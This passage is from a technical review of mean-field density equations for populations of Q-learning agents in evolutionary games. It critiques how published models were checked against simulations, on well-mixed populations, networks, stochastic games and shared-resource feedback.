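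Lowering α and running proportionally more rounds tests the small-step limit, because the equation's prediction stays the same. If payoffs change during the game, the changes must occur proportionally later as well.

The number of opponents each agent meets should be tested separately from population size, because a larger population does not remove the noise from meeting only a few of its members. Noise can even change which strategy prevails. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma adjust their strategies by gradient ascent. The population ended in defection when all agents learned at the same rate, but in a largely cooperative state when the simulation added small random perturbations to their updates. Such noise could come from agents estimating their gradient from a sample of opponents. An equation that contains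 only the expected change would predict defection in both cases.

### The 2019 experiments

Hu and colleagues tested their 2019 model on populations of 1,000 agents with α = 0.1 and τ = 2. Each agent met either 50 or 999 opponents per round, and the results are averages over 100 runs for each setting. The table shows the four games and the rest points given by the softmax formula.

| Game (action 1, action 2) | Action 1 earns against 1; against 2 | Action 2 earns against 1; against 2 | Rest points (share of action 1) |
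| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3; 0 | 5; 1 | 10% |
| Choosing sides (left, right) | 1; −1 | −1; 1 | 2%, 50% (unstable), 98% |
| Stag hunt (hare, stag) | 1; 2 | 0; 4 | 2% |
| Hawk–dove (dove, hawk) | 1; 0 | 2; −1 | 50% |

The published prisoner's dilemma table mistakenly gives a defector a payoff of 0 against a cooperator instead of 5. Anyone who copied the table into a program would simulate a different game, in which cooperation rises to 99.7% instead of falling to 10%.

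Hu and colleagues drew the starting values from Beta distributions stretched between the game's lowest and highest payoffs, using Beta(20, 80) for action 1 and Beta(10, 90) for action 2. A Beta(a, b) distribution has its mean a fraction a/(a + b) of the way along its interval, and it gets narrower as a and b grow. In the choosing-sides game, the mean starting values were therefore −0.6 for left and −0.8 for right, and about 60% of agents chose left at first.

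They then tried three other starts in the stag hunt. In one, the values of both actions were high, and in another, only the value of hare was high. In the third, both values averaged 1.5, but the values of stag were three times as widely spread as those of hare. The third is the most interesting for a density model, because the two actions would be identical in a model that tracked only the means.

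In all these tests, with either number of opponents, the equation's mean values and mean policies closely followed the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the equation predicts these averages accurately in populations of this size.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues inferred from the overlapping means that the equation describes the whole distribution of Q-values almost precisely, but they did not compare any distributions. They kept N and α fixed throughout. They also did not test the case where each agent meets only one opponent per round, which they note is common in research on how social norms emerge.

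The starts in the stag hunt were a milder test than they appear. Hu and colleagues expected the outcome to depend heavily on the initial shares because the game has two equilibria. At τ = 2, however, the equation has only one rest point, so different starts can lead to different paths but not to different final states. (The three extra starts lie between 0 and 3, as if hunting stag together paid 3, whereas the printed payoff is 4. With 3 there is still only one rest point, at 50%.)

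### What the reviewers said

The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published the three reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). Reviewer 1 called the paper incremental and its experiments insufficient, saying they offered no insight and would not help anyone design a new algorithm. Reviewer 2 found the same experiments very convincing and also noticed the incorrect cell in the prisoner's dilemma table, but the published version still contains the error.

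Reviewer 3 liked the theory but asked exactly how the simulations worked. The published pseudocode specifies that an agent chooses once per round, averages its payoffs over all its games and then learns. But it allows an agent to meet the same opponent twice, so its 999 games may involve fewer than 999 opponents. Reviewer 3 also asked whether the step from a discrete update to a rate of change is valid only as the learning rate α goes to zero. It is, and a test with several values of α would have shown how much this matters at α = 0.1.

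In the decision NeurIPS published with the reviews, the area chair recommended acceptance because the model was original enough as a theoretical contribution. The chair listed the complaint about the experiments but did not dispute it.

### When the average hides a failure

Suppose that in the choosing-sides game the values of left and right start with the same distribution. The equation treats both sides alike, so it predicts that the share of agents choosing left stays at 50%. In a simulation, chance soon gives one side a small lead. Choosing that side then earns a higher reward, and the lead grows until about 98% of agents choose it. Half of the runs end on the left and half on the right, so the average share choosing left over 100 runs is about 50%, give or take 5 points. This average matches the equation's prediction, but each run ends about 48 points away from it.

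Plotting all the runs would reveal the split, as would measuring each run's error before averaging. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* does the latter, using the root-mean-square gap between each simulated path and the predicted one. In this example, the average error per run would approach 48 points. Shading the standard deviation between runs, as Hu and colleagues did in some of their 2022 plots, also reveals a split.

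The 2019 averages probably do not hide a failure of this kind. The choosing-sides game was the only one with two stable outcomes, and its population started ten percentage points from the line dividing them. With 1,000 agents, chance typically moves the share by only 1.6 percentage points in a round.

Replicates at the same setting split between outcomes more often when the population is small. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* counted how many replicate populations ended up cooperating when learning rates varied between agents. With 10 agents, some replicates cooperated and others did not at many settings. With 1,000 agents, nearly all replicates at a given setting ended the same way. The outcome depends on how the agents' strategies are distributed partway through learning, and in a large population chance hardly changes that distribution.

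Even if all 100 runs end the same way, the other outcome may have a probability of up to about 3%.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

A population can also split within a single run, and then even the mean of that run is misleading. Suppose the equation predicts that five agents choose Mac with probabilities 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, but the simulated agents have 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Both means are 0.5. The Wasserstein distance W₁, which the convergence theorems use, measures the difference. For a single number per agent, one sorts both lists, pairs the entries by rank and averages the gaps:

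W₁ = (0.36 + 0.28 + 0 + 0.28 + 0.36)/5 = 0.256.

The average agent would have to change its probability by about 26 points to match the prediction.

*K-averaging agent-based model* (2021) uses the W₂ distance to show how fast a population approaches its final distribution. W₂ is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large gaps more weight than W₁ does. If the equation puts all 100 agents at 0 but the simulation puts one of them at 1, W₁ is 0.01 and W₂ is 0.1. W₂ is therefore better for finding a few agents stuck with badly outdated values.

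When each agent has two or more values, computing W₁ requires finding the pairing with the smallest total distance, which standard software can do for 1,000 agents. Comparing each value separately can miss differences between populations. Suppose one population has agents at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and another has agents at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each value has the same distribution in both, but the agents in the first population are indifferent between the actions, while those in the second prefer opposite actions. The W₁ distance between the joint distributions is 1.

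Even a perfect equation would not give a distance of zero, because a finite sample never matches a density exactly. If 1,000 agents are spread at random over an interval of length 1, their distance from the uniform density is about 0.01. Drawing N artificial agents from the predicted density and measuring their distance from it gives this baseline for any prediction. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) points out that how fast the baseline falls as N grows depends on the structure of the distribution and not necessarily on the dimension of the space. Agents who lie along a curve, as the random players in the earlier example do, therefore need a much smaller sample to reach the same baseline than agents who fill the whole space.

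The results for the random players also show that comparing means can miss much of the error. With α = 0.1, their mean distance from the payoff after 20 rounds differs from the prediction by only 0.010, but W₁ is 0.069. Adding agents does not reduce W₁, but it falls to 0.021 with α = 0.01 and 200 rounds. This suggests that the error comes from the small-step limit, since it changes with α but not with N.

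With 1,000 agents, the randomness of each simulation run does not seriously obscure the shape of the density, although Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that it usually does. If a bar of the predicted histogram should contain 100 agents, a simulation will typically be within about 10 of that. Simulated histograms would have been easy to add to the paper's plots of the predicted densities.

### The stated range of validity

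Hu and colleagues recommend their 2022 model for hundreds of agents or more and for smooth densities, such as Beta or normal distributions.

This advice is sensible, but the paper's experiments don't establish it, because all its comparisons used 1,000 agents. How many agents are enough also depends on the game. A population of 200 may follow the equation closely in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one rest point, but reach different outcomes from run to run near a critical mass. The warning about smoothness seems too strict. In one of the paper's tests, every agent starts with the same values, so the initial density is not smooth at all, yet the equation still predicts the average well.

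### Simulating 200,000 learners

Some questions are better studied by simulation from the start. These include questions about a few dozen agents, about how often each of two outcomes occurs, and about agents who keep the same partners. Simulation is also better when each agent's state consists of many numbers, or when the expected change in that state is hard to derive.

The 2026 study by Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 learners, so size alone is no longer a reason to avoid simulation. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024), an earlier version of that study, describes the method. In each step, the program shuffles the population, pairs all the agents at random and computes every update in one batch of matrix operations. Thousands of steps take seconds on a consumer graphics card.

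The comparison covered two learning rules. Under policy gradient, an agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff against its current opponent. Under LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), the agent also accounts for how its own policy will affect the opponent's next learning step. All populations started with policies scattered around an even mix of actions.

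| Game | Policy-gradient learners | LOLA learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | All settle on hare | All settle on stag |
| Hawk–dove | Most become near-certain hawks or doves | The same, but the population's average takes longer to settle |
| Rock–paper–scissors | Three groups, each playing almost only one action | All mix the three actions equally |

The stag hunt result depends on the payoff for hunting stag together. In mixed populations, enough LOLA learners can also shift the policy-gradient learners towards stag.

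Hawk–dove shows why comparing means is not enough. The average policy settles at the mixed equilibrium, where hawks and doves earn the same, but most agents play one action almost all the time. A population in which every agent mixed the two actions could have the same mean. Two LOLA agents who learn only against each other instead both end up playing hawk 70% of the time, which is not an equilibrium.

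A continuity equation for the policy-gradient learners would predict the average correctly but miss the population's split into committed hawks and committed doves. If x is an agent's probability of playing hawk, its expected rate of change is 2αx²(1 − x)²(R_1 − R_2). Once hawks and doves earn the same, this rate is zero for everyone, so the equation predicts that all agents stop where they are. In the simulation they keep moving, because each opponent is more or less hawkish than the average. These random steps are large for undecided agents and tiny for committed ones, so agents wander until x is near 0 or 1 and then tend to stay there. Bouteiller and colleagues explain the three groups in rock–paper–scissors in much the same way.

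The paper uses a learning rate of α = 1 throughout and states that the rate affects only the speed of the dynamics. But the average moves at a rate proportional to α, while random steps spread the agents at a rate proportional to α². With a learning rate ten times smaller, the average should take about ten times as long to settle and the split about a hundred times as long. A simulation that stopped once the average had settled could then miss the split.

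Their results also depend on random pairing. If the same two agents always met, each pair would end up with one hawk and one dove, so half the population would be hawks however much hawks lose by fighting each other. With random pairing, the share of hawks depends on that loss, and is one third if two fighting hawks lose 2 each.

### What the equation still offers

Finding the critical mass is a stronger reason to use the equation than saving computing time, because simulation is already fast. The critical mass is an unstable rest point, and the equation for the rest points gives it immediately. A simulation moves away from it, so finding it by simulation requires trying many starting conditions.

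Parameter sweeps also benefit. In the product choice game, a simulated sweep with short runs would underestimate the threshold of τ ≈ 7.84, because populations just below it leave Windows slowly.

The velocity field can also explain a simulation or predict how it will end. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* derives a condition under which a population that no longer forgives defection must end with everyone defecting. Checking the condition requires only a single average over the agents' current strategies. In a 15,000-step simulation, the population with equal learning rates met this condition by step 1,900, so its outcome was certain by then.

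When an equation and a simulation disagree, the form of the disagreement suggests where to look:

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong speed, right final state | Different units of time; several updates per round; a velocity without the factor p_j(q) | Compare both with the exact solution for τ = 0 |
| Wrong winner in every run | A payoff entered wrongly; τ used as 1/τ; different starting values; a replicator equation applied to asynchronous learners; noise from few opponents | Start the solver from the simulated agents' own values, then raise the number of opponents |
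| Different winners from run to run | A start near a critical mass; too few agents | Count the outcomes and raise N |
| Right mean, missing spread | Finite learning steps; random opponents | Lower α or raise the number of opponents; add a diffusion term |
| More spread in the solution than in the simulation | Numerical diffusion on a coarse grid | Halve the width of the cells |
| Results that drift with N | Chance variation in the action shares, especially where payoffs are curved or jump | Quadruple N and see whether the error in the average falls to a quarter |

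## Populations on networks and in changing environments

In the well-mixed equation, every agent plays against the whole population, or against new opponents drawn from it each round. On a network, an agent plays only against its neighbours, which are the same in every round. The number of neighbours is the agent's degree, k.

Suppose half the agents in the product choice game choose Mac with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.05, and each agent has four neighbours picked at random. The Mac share is one half, so the well-mixed equation gives Mac a payoff of 1. But one agent in sixteen has four neighbours who favour Mac and earns 1.45 on average from choosing Mac, while another one in sixteen has four who favour Windows and earns 0.55 on average from the same choice. These differences last from round to round, so two agents with the same values can keep moving in different directions.

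At first the differences average out, because an agent's values have nothing to do with its neighbours' values. Learning changes this. An agent surrounded by Mac owners comes to prefer Macs, which raises the payoff of Macs for its neighbours. After a while, agents with high values for Mac mostly have neighbours who also value Macs highly. In a game with pairwise payoffs U_ji, the average payoff of action j for agents with values q is then

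R_j(q) = Σ_i U_ji P(i | q),

where P(i | q) is the probability that a neighbour of such an agent plays action i. The well-mixed equation sets P(i | q) equal to the population share o_i for everyone.

The error can be as large as the payoffs. In the choosing-sides game, a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays −1. Suppose 1,000 slow learners with τ = 2 play it on a ring, and one half of the ring has settled on left and the other half on right. An agent well inside the left half has neighbours who choose left 98% of the time, so left pays it 0.96, right pays it −0.96, and it continues to favour left. But left's share of the whole population is 50%, and under the well-mixed equation both sides then pay zero and the even split is unstable.

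The problem is mildest when everyone has many neighbours, because a large neighbourhood resembles the population unless the network has separate communities. Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025), in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, note that mean-field methods work efficiently on dense and moderately sparse networks, but that realistic, sparser networks remain largely unsolved. One can also keep a separate equation for every agent instead of one for the population density. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) does this for Q-learners on random networks and derives how the expected number of neighbours affects whether they converge, including in networks made up of communities.

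### Regular graphs

In a regular graph every agent has the same degree, as on a ring or a square lattice. Chu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*, were the first to model the density of Q-values on such graphs. They list the possible neighbour configurations γ = (γ_1, …, γ_m), where γ_i is the number of neighbours playing action i. They then assume that each neighbour plays action i with probability o_i, independently of the others. The probability of a configuration is therefore multinomial:

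P(γ) = k!/(γ_1! … γ_m!) × o_1^γ_1 … o_m^γ_m.

With four neighbours and shares of 40% and 60%, for example, the chance of two neighbours playing each action is 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.3456. An agent that plays action j in configuration γ changes its value by

α(Σ_i U_ji γ_i/k − q_j).

This change is linear in γ, and the average of γ_i/k is o_i. Averaging over all configurations therefore gives the well-mixed velocity again, which does not depend on k. Yet the predictions that Chu and colleagues plot depend on k and match the simulations.

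The printed equation cannot explain this. It lacks a minus sign and, like the printed equation for regret-minimising agents, has the velocity outside the derivative. Even with the sign corrected, it would lose 98% of the agents within ten rounds at α = 0.4. In one test, all agents started with values of zero. A continuity equation would keep them at a single point, whereas real learners with α = 0.4 scatter widely. Chu and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted and simulated densities consistent in a prisoner's dilemma after 5 and 100 rounds. Their calculation therefore probably moved agents by a separate jump for each configuration, which preserves the noise that comes from having few neighbours.

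This noise would explain why agents with fewer neighbours cooperated more, which was their main finding. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. The finding holds for a given b, but the effect was marginal when b was close to 1.

The payoff from defection is on average b times the payoff from cooperation, and it is also b times as noisy. As in the stag hunt with random opponents, this extra noise biases agents against defection. The noise also spreads the agents' values, which pulls the average choice towards one half. Both effects favour cooperation, and both vanish at b = 1, where the two actions are identical. For b = 2, τ = 2 and α = 0.4, a rough calculation gives 36% cooperation when each agent has two neighbours and 34% when each has 99.

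The comparisons averaged 100 runs of 100 agents, on lattices and on random regular graphs. The model followed the mean values and policies closely in the prisoner's dilemma, in hawk–dove and in a common-interest game that pays 1 for matching on the first action and 2 for matching on the second. The model still treats neighbours as independent, but these games hardly test that assumption. At τ = 2 each has a single resting point, so rival clusters like those on the ring cannot last. The choosing-sides game on a lattice would have been a harder test.

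### Agents with few neighbours

Most real networks are not regular. *A formal model for multiagent Q-learning on graphs* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to random graphs and to scale-free graphs, in which a few agents have very many neighbours and most have few. The model's predictions matched simulations across several typical games and starting conditions. The differences between a regular graph and another graph of the same average degree came largely from the agents with low degrees.

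The noise from small neighbourhoods may explain this. The variance of an agent's average payoff is inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, k, so agents with few neighbours contribute most of the noise. The Barabási–Albert network, a standard scale-free model, grows by adding agents that tend to link to those with many links already. In a large network of this type with an average degree of 4, half the agents have only two neighbours. The average of 1/k is about 0.37, compared with 0.25 in a regular graph of degree 4, so the noise variance is about one and a half times as large. The few agents with a hundred neighbours barely affect the average of 1/k.

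Unequal degrees also make neighbours unrepresentative of the population. An agent with many links appears in many neighbourhoods. In the same network, agents with two neighbours make up half the population but only a quarter of the neighbours that agents meet. If agents with different degrees behave differently, the shares that matter for payoffs are

Σ_k k ρ(k) o_j^(k) / Σ_k k ρ(k),

where ρ(k) is the fraction of agents with degree k and o_j^(k) is the share of those agents choosing action j. A model can track these shares by keeping one density for each degree. It needs no extra coordinates, but it still ignores any clustering of like-minded agents.

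### When each pair has its own game

In a stochastic game, what the players do now affects which game they play next. In *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Stochastic Games*, Chu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) consider a population in which everyone plays everyone else. Each pair of agents has its own state, which determines the pair's current payoffs. In each round, an agent chooses one action for all its games and learns from the average payoff without looking ahead.

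In one of their examples, a pair is either in a stag hunt or in a prisoner's dilemma:

| State | Cooperate against a cooperator; a defector | Defect against a cooperator; a defector | What changes the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | 1; 0 | 0.1; 0.1 | Mutual defection |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1; −0.1 | 1.2; 0 | Mutual cooperation |

If the two agents cooperate with fixed probabilities x and y, they leave the stag hunt with probability (1 − x)(1 − y) per round and return to it with probability xy. In the long run they spend a fraction

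xy / [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

of their time there. For two agents who both cooperate 80% of the time, this is 94%. For two who cooperate 20% of the time, it is 6%, and for one of each it is 50%.

Suppose half the population cooperates 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Overall, half the games are stag hunts and half of all actions are cooperative, so a mean-field calculation gives every agent a payoff of 0.35 for defecting. But the frequent cooperators are mostly in stag hunts, where defecting yields 0.1 whatever the other agent does. Defecting would give them only 0.16 on average, while it gives the frequent defectors 0.38. The mean-field calculation fails even though every agent meets the entire population, because an agent's own behaviour affects which games it plays.

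Pair approximation, a method from statistical physics, tracks the frequency of each kind of linked pair instead of each kind of individual. For Q-learners, this frequency is a density g(q, s, q′, t), the fraction of pairs in which one agent has values q, the other has values q′, and their game is in state s. This density determines which states and opponents an agent with values q typically faces, and hence its payoffs R_j(q), which go into the usual velocity α p_j(q)(R_j(q) − q_j).

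Using g doubles the number of dimensions. With two actions, g has four continuous coordinates, so a grid with 100 points along each would need 100 million cells for every state. On a complete graph, following a sample of points requires far fewer values. A sample of 900 points forms about 405,000 pairs, and a game with two states needs one probability for each pair.

Chu and colleagues compared the model with 500 runs of 1,000 agents, using α = 0.4 and τ = 2. The model reproduced the mean values, the mean policies and the proportion of pairs in each state, whether the agents all started alike or with varied values. With only ten agents, the average over runs still agreed with the model, although individual runs fluctuated a lot. The model also worked with 500 agents at α = 0.7 and at τ = 10.

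Switching between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma produced much more cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma alone. In another test, pairs switched between two prisoner's dilemmas with temptations of 1.5 and 1.2. Under one rule, mutual cooperation always led to the higher-temptation game, and any other outcome led to the lower-temptation game. At a cooperation level of 40%, this rule puts 84% of pairs in the lower-temptation game. A second rule, with random transitions, puts only 56% there, and agents cooperated less. The agents do not look ahead to the next game, so the rules affect cooperation only by changing which payoffs they experience most often.

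According to *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, Yuan and colleagues extended this line of work from the complete graph to networks in *Dynamics of Q-Learning in Networked Stochastic Games* (2026), also using pair approximation.

### Fast states and slow values

Geng and colleagues model agents on a network who do look ahead. Each agent keeps a separate value for every action in every state, and counts future payoffs with a discount factor. Two states and two actions give four values per agent and eight per pair. The equation for the density of linked pairs has three kinds of terms:

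∂g/∂t = (pairs entering state s − pairs leaving it) − ∇_q·(v(q) g) − ∇_q′·(v(q′) g) + diffusion.

The first part is a master equation for jumps between states. The middle terms are the familiar flow of values, with one term for each agent in the pair. The diffusion comes from random choices and transitions.

These terms differ in size. The state of a game can change in every round, however slowly the agents learn, but the flow of values is proportional to α and the diffusion to α². When α is very small, learning therefore has two phases. In the fast phase, the states of each pair settle into a stationary distribution while the values hardly move. In the slow phase, the values drift as if that distribution were a fixed environment, although it adjusts at once to each change in policy. To model the slow phase, Geng and colleagues compute the stationary distribution for each pair of values,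 use it to find the velocities, and drop the state changes and the diffusion, which leaves a continuity equation for pairs.

They tested this on a lattice of 100 agents with α = 0.001, averaging ten runs. Both states were prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating had a cost of 0.5 and gave the other player a benefit of 5 in the rich state and 1.2 in the poor one. The next state was rich with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation and 0.3 after any other outcome. The states settled within one round, and the slow equation then matched the mean policies closely.

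The fast phase is fast largely because of this particular rule. The current state affects the probability of moving to the rich state only through the agents' choices. If agents cooperate equally often in both states, the distribution settles in one round. Even if they always cooperate in one state and never in the other, which is the extreme case, its distance from the stationary distribution halves every round. Geng and colleagues found that the separation works for α below 0.001, but the limit must depend on the game. If states changed about once in a thousand rounds, agents learning at α = 0.001 would adapt about as fast as the environment changed, and one would need the full equation.

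Degree does not cancel from this model. An agent can update its values for state s only if at least one of its k games is in that state. If each game is in state s with probability π, the velocity therefore contains the factor

1 − (1 − π)^k.

For a state that occurs in 10% of games, the factor is 0.34 with four neighbours and almost 1 with 99. Simulations on random regular graphs confirmed that agents with more neighbours learn faster.

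The simulated agents ended up cooperating almost all the time in both states. Cooperation did not emerge when both states had a benefit of 1.2, so the prospect of staying in the rich state supported it. However, the printed selectivity of τ = 1 is inconsistent with near-constant cooperation. If everyone always cooperated, the value of cooperating would exceed that of defecting by 1.02, and softmax choice at τ = 1 would then produce only 74% cooperation. The plotted runs may have used a higher selectivity.

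### Correlations that remain

The pair equation for Q-learners captures the link between agents' values and the states of their games, but not the clustering of values on the ring. In Geng and colleagues' equation, each agent's velocity depends on its own values and on the neighbours that agents with those values typically have, but not on the particular neighbour in the pair. So if neighbours' values start out independent, they stay independent in the model.

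On a sparse network, a single neighbour can noticeably change an agent's payoffs. Suppose one of an agent's four neighbours chooses left 90% of the time and the other three choose it 50% of the time. On average, 60% of the neighbours' choices are left, so in the choosing-sides game the agent's expected payoff from left is 0.2 instead of 0. A pair equation could include this effect by giving the known neighbour a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours, and typical neighbours the remaining weight. Two neighbours could then pull each other towards the same side. The equation would still miss longer chains of influence, because it assumes that an agent's other neighbours have no links to the known one.

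Research on imitation gives an idea of what such correlations can do. In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) study agents who copy their neighbours and are more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more. Each link is either rich, which favours defection, or depleted, which favours cooperation. Cooperation tends to make links rich. A mean-field model needs only four equations, because these agents have a strategy but no values. For a well-mixed population, the model can produce either lasting oscillations or two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full defection.

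Sparse networks can remove both the second stable outcome and the oscillations, leaving a steady intermediate level of cooperation. The mean-field model was wrong about both the kind of long-run behaviour and its timing. Pair approximation captures the change and generally agrees better with simulations on sparse networks. Imitation creates clusters directly because copying makes neighbours alike, so sparse networks may have a weaker effect on Q-learners.

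### A resource that everyone shares

The environment can also be common to all. In the September 2026 framework by Wang, Hua and Liu, Q-learners on a network share a resource n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (abundant). Its level determines the payoffs:

R(n) = (1 − n)R⁽⁰⁾ + nR⁽¹⁾,

where R⁽⁰⁾ and R⁽¹⁾ are the payoff tables at the two extremes. Each agent averages its payoffs over its neighbours. After each round the resource changes by

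(1/ε) n(1 − n)(θ o_C − o_D),

where o_C and o_D are the population's average probabilities of cooperating and defecting. Any result below 0 or above 1 becomes 0 or 1. The resource grows when o_C exceeds 1/(1 + θ), and a larger ε makes it respond more slowly. A transport equation for the density of Q-values supplies o_C, and the resource feeds back into the payoffs in its velocity.

The experiments combine two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator receives 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector receives 5 and 1 against the same opponents. In the harmony game, a cooperator receives 5 and 1, respectively, and a defector receives 3 and 0, so cooperation is always better. Under compensatory feedback, agents play the harmony game when the resource is depleted and the prisoner's dilemma when it is abundant. Reinforcing feedback reverses this.

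The main test used compensatory feedback with 1,000 agents, α = 0.4, τ = 2, θ = 2 and ε = 10. Wang, Hua and Liu averaged 100 runs on each of four kinds of network with a mean degree of 4: random regular graphs, Erdős–Rényi graphs (which link agents at random), Barabási–Albert networks, and random geometric graphs (which link agents close together in space). For a given starting state, the equation gives the same prediction for all four, because k cancels from its expected payoffs as it does for regular graphs.

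The predicted curves generally followed the simulations. The fit was worst on the geometric graphs, especially for the resource. Local clusters can form more easily on these graphs because an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other. In a plane, about 59% of pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked, compared with 0.4% in an Erdős–Rényi graph of this size.

Wang, Hua and Liu also measured the root-mean-square error of each run for average degrees of 4, 10 and 16 and a range of population sizes. The errors were of the order of 0.01 on every network. They generally fell as the population grew and were largest at degree 4, which fits noise from small populations and small neighbourhoods. Agents without neighbours add slightly to the error at low degrees. They make up about 1.8% of the population in an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 4, and they end up choosing at random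 because their payoff is always zero.

In the long run, the resource can settle between its extremes only if o_C = 1/(1 + θ), which is one third for θ = 2. The softmax formula then gives the resource level at which agents cooperate that often, n = 0.63. The same reasoning explains why, in the late-time simulations, the learned value of cooperation fell below that of defection at nearly the same θ for every selectivity. The two values are equal when o_C is one half, which requires θ = 1 whatever τ is.

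### Collapse when the resource responds too fast

With ε = 0.1 and a low initial level of cooperation, the resource disappears in the first round. For θ = 2 and a half-full resource, this happens whenever less than about 27% of the population cooperates. The agents have no time to learn, and the resource never recovers because its change is proportional to its current level, n.

Under compensatory feedback, the agents then learn to cooperate, because depletion has turned the game into a harmony game, but their cooperation can no longer restore the resource. This outcome depends on updating the resource round by round. If the resource changed continuously, it would become very small without reaching zero, and it would grow back once more than a third of the agents cooperated. The collapse is therefore realistic only if the resource can truly run out, as a fish stock can. With ε of 2, 5 or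 10, the resource survives and the population settles at an intermediate state.

Under reinforcing feedback, depletion makes defection the better choice, so a collapse sustains itself even without an absorbing limit at zero. The resource collapsed for ε = 0.1, 2 and 5. With ε = 10, the agents had enough time to learn to cooperate, and cooperation and the resource both rose to high levels. The outcome also depended on the starting point. A population that began with little cooperation and a poor resource ended in depletion even at θ = 2, while better starting conditions led to abundance.

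Wang, Hua and Liu obtained these findings about response times and starting points from the transport equation and did not check them against simulations. They measured errors only under compensatory feedback. Simulation checks matter here because the equation simplifies the velocity in a way that affects speed.

### Replacing an agent's choices with the average

The velocity contains the population average o_j in place of the agent's own probability p_j(q). A split population shows how large the resulting error can be. Let half the agents choose an action with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.05, so the average is 0.5. If these probabilities and the payoff stay fixed and α = 0.4, errors in the agents' values for that action shrink as follows:

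| Agent's probability of the action | True rate | Model's rate | True error left after 10 rounds | Model's error left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.95α | 0.5α | 2% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.05α | 0.5α | 82% | 14% |

The model is almost two times too slow for the first group and ten times too fast for the second. These discrepancies do not cancel, and on average 42% of the initial error remains, three times what the model predicts.

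Using an agent's own probability of cooperating in the velocity, instead of the averaged velocity, can change how soon agents switch. Under reinforcing feedback with an abundant resource and half the population cooperating, cooperation yields a payoff of 3 and defection 1.5. A defector who values defection correctly at 1.5 but cooperation at only 0.03 cooperates 5% of the time. If the payoffs stayed the same, the averaged velocity would make this agent equally likely to cooperate or defect after about 3.4 rounds. With the agent's own probability in the velocity, this would take about 11 rounds, because the agent rarely tries cooperating.

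The good fit in the published tests does not rule out such errors. The tests use three starting distributions, with initial cooperation of about 3%, 50% and 94%. In the first and last, nearly all agents lean the same way, so the average is a fair substitute for most of them. In the middle one, most agents are undecided, and only about 5% have a probability of cooperating below 0.05 or above 0.95. None of the three resembles the split population. The substitution also leaves the resting points unchanged, so any part of a run after the population settles lowers the average error without testing the substitution.

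The final cooperation levels in the two games with fixed payoffs should be reliable, as should the intermediate resting point under compensatory feedback. The map of late-time outcomes across τ and θ is also reliable because it comes from simulations. Predictions are less reliable when they depend on how fast agents learn relative to how fast the resource changes. These include how large ε must be to avoid a collapse and which starting points lead to abundance under reinforcing feedback. If many committed defectors underrate cooperation, the model will overestimate how quickly they learn and may predict a recovery where the real population would exhaust the resource. The predicted density may also have the wrong shape, since the model shrinks everyone's errors at the same rate.

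The substitution is also unnecessary. Using the agent's own probability in the velocity adds no unknowns, because the density still determines the shares, and the shares and the resource determine the payoffs. A solver that follows a sample of points already computes p_j(q) for every point to find the average, so using it in the velocity would mean changing one line of code. Rerunning the reinforcing cases this way, alongside simulations from a split start, would show whether the thresholds for collapse hold.
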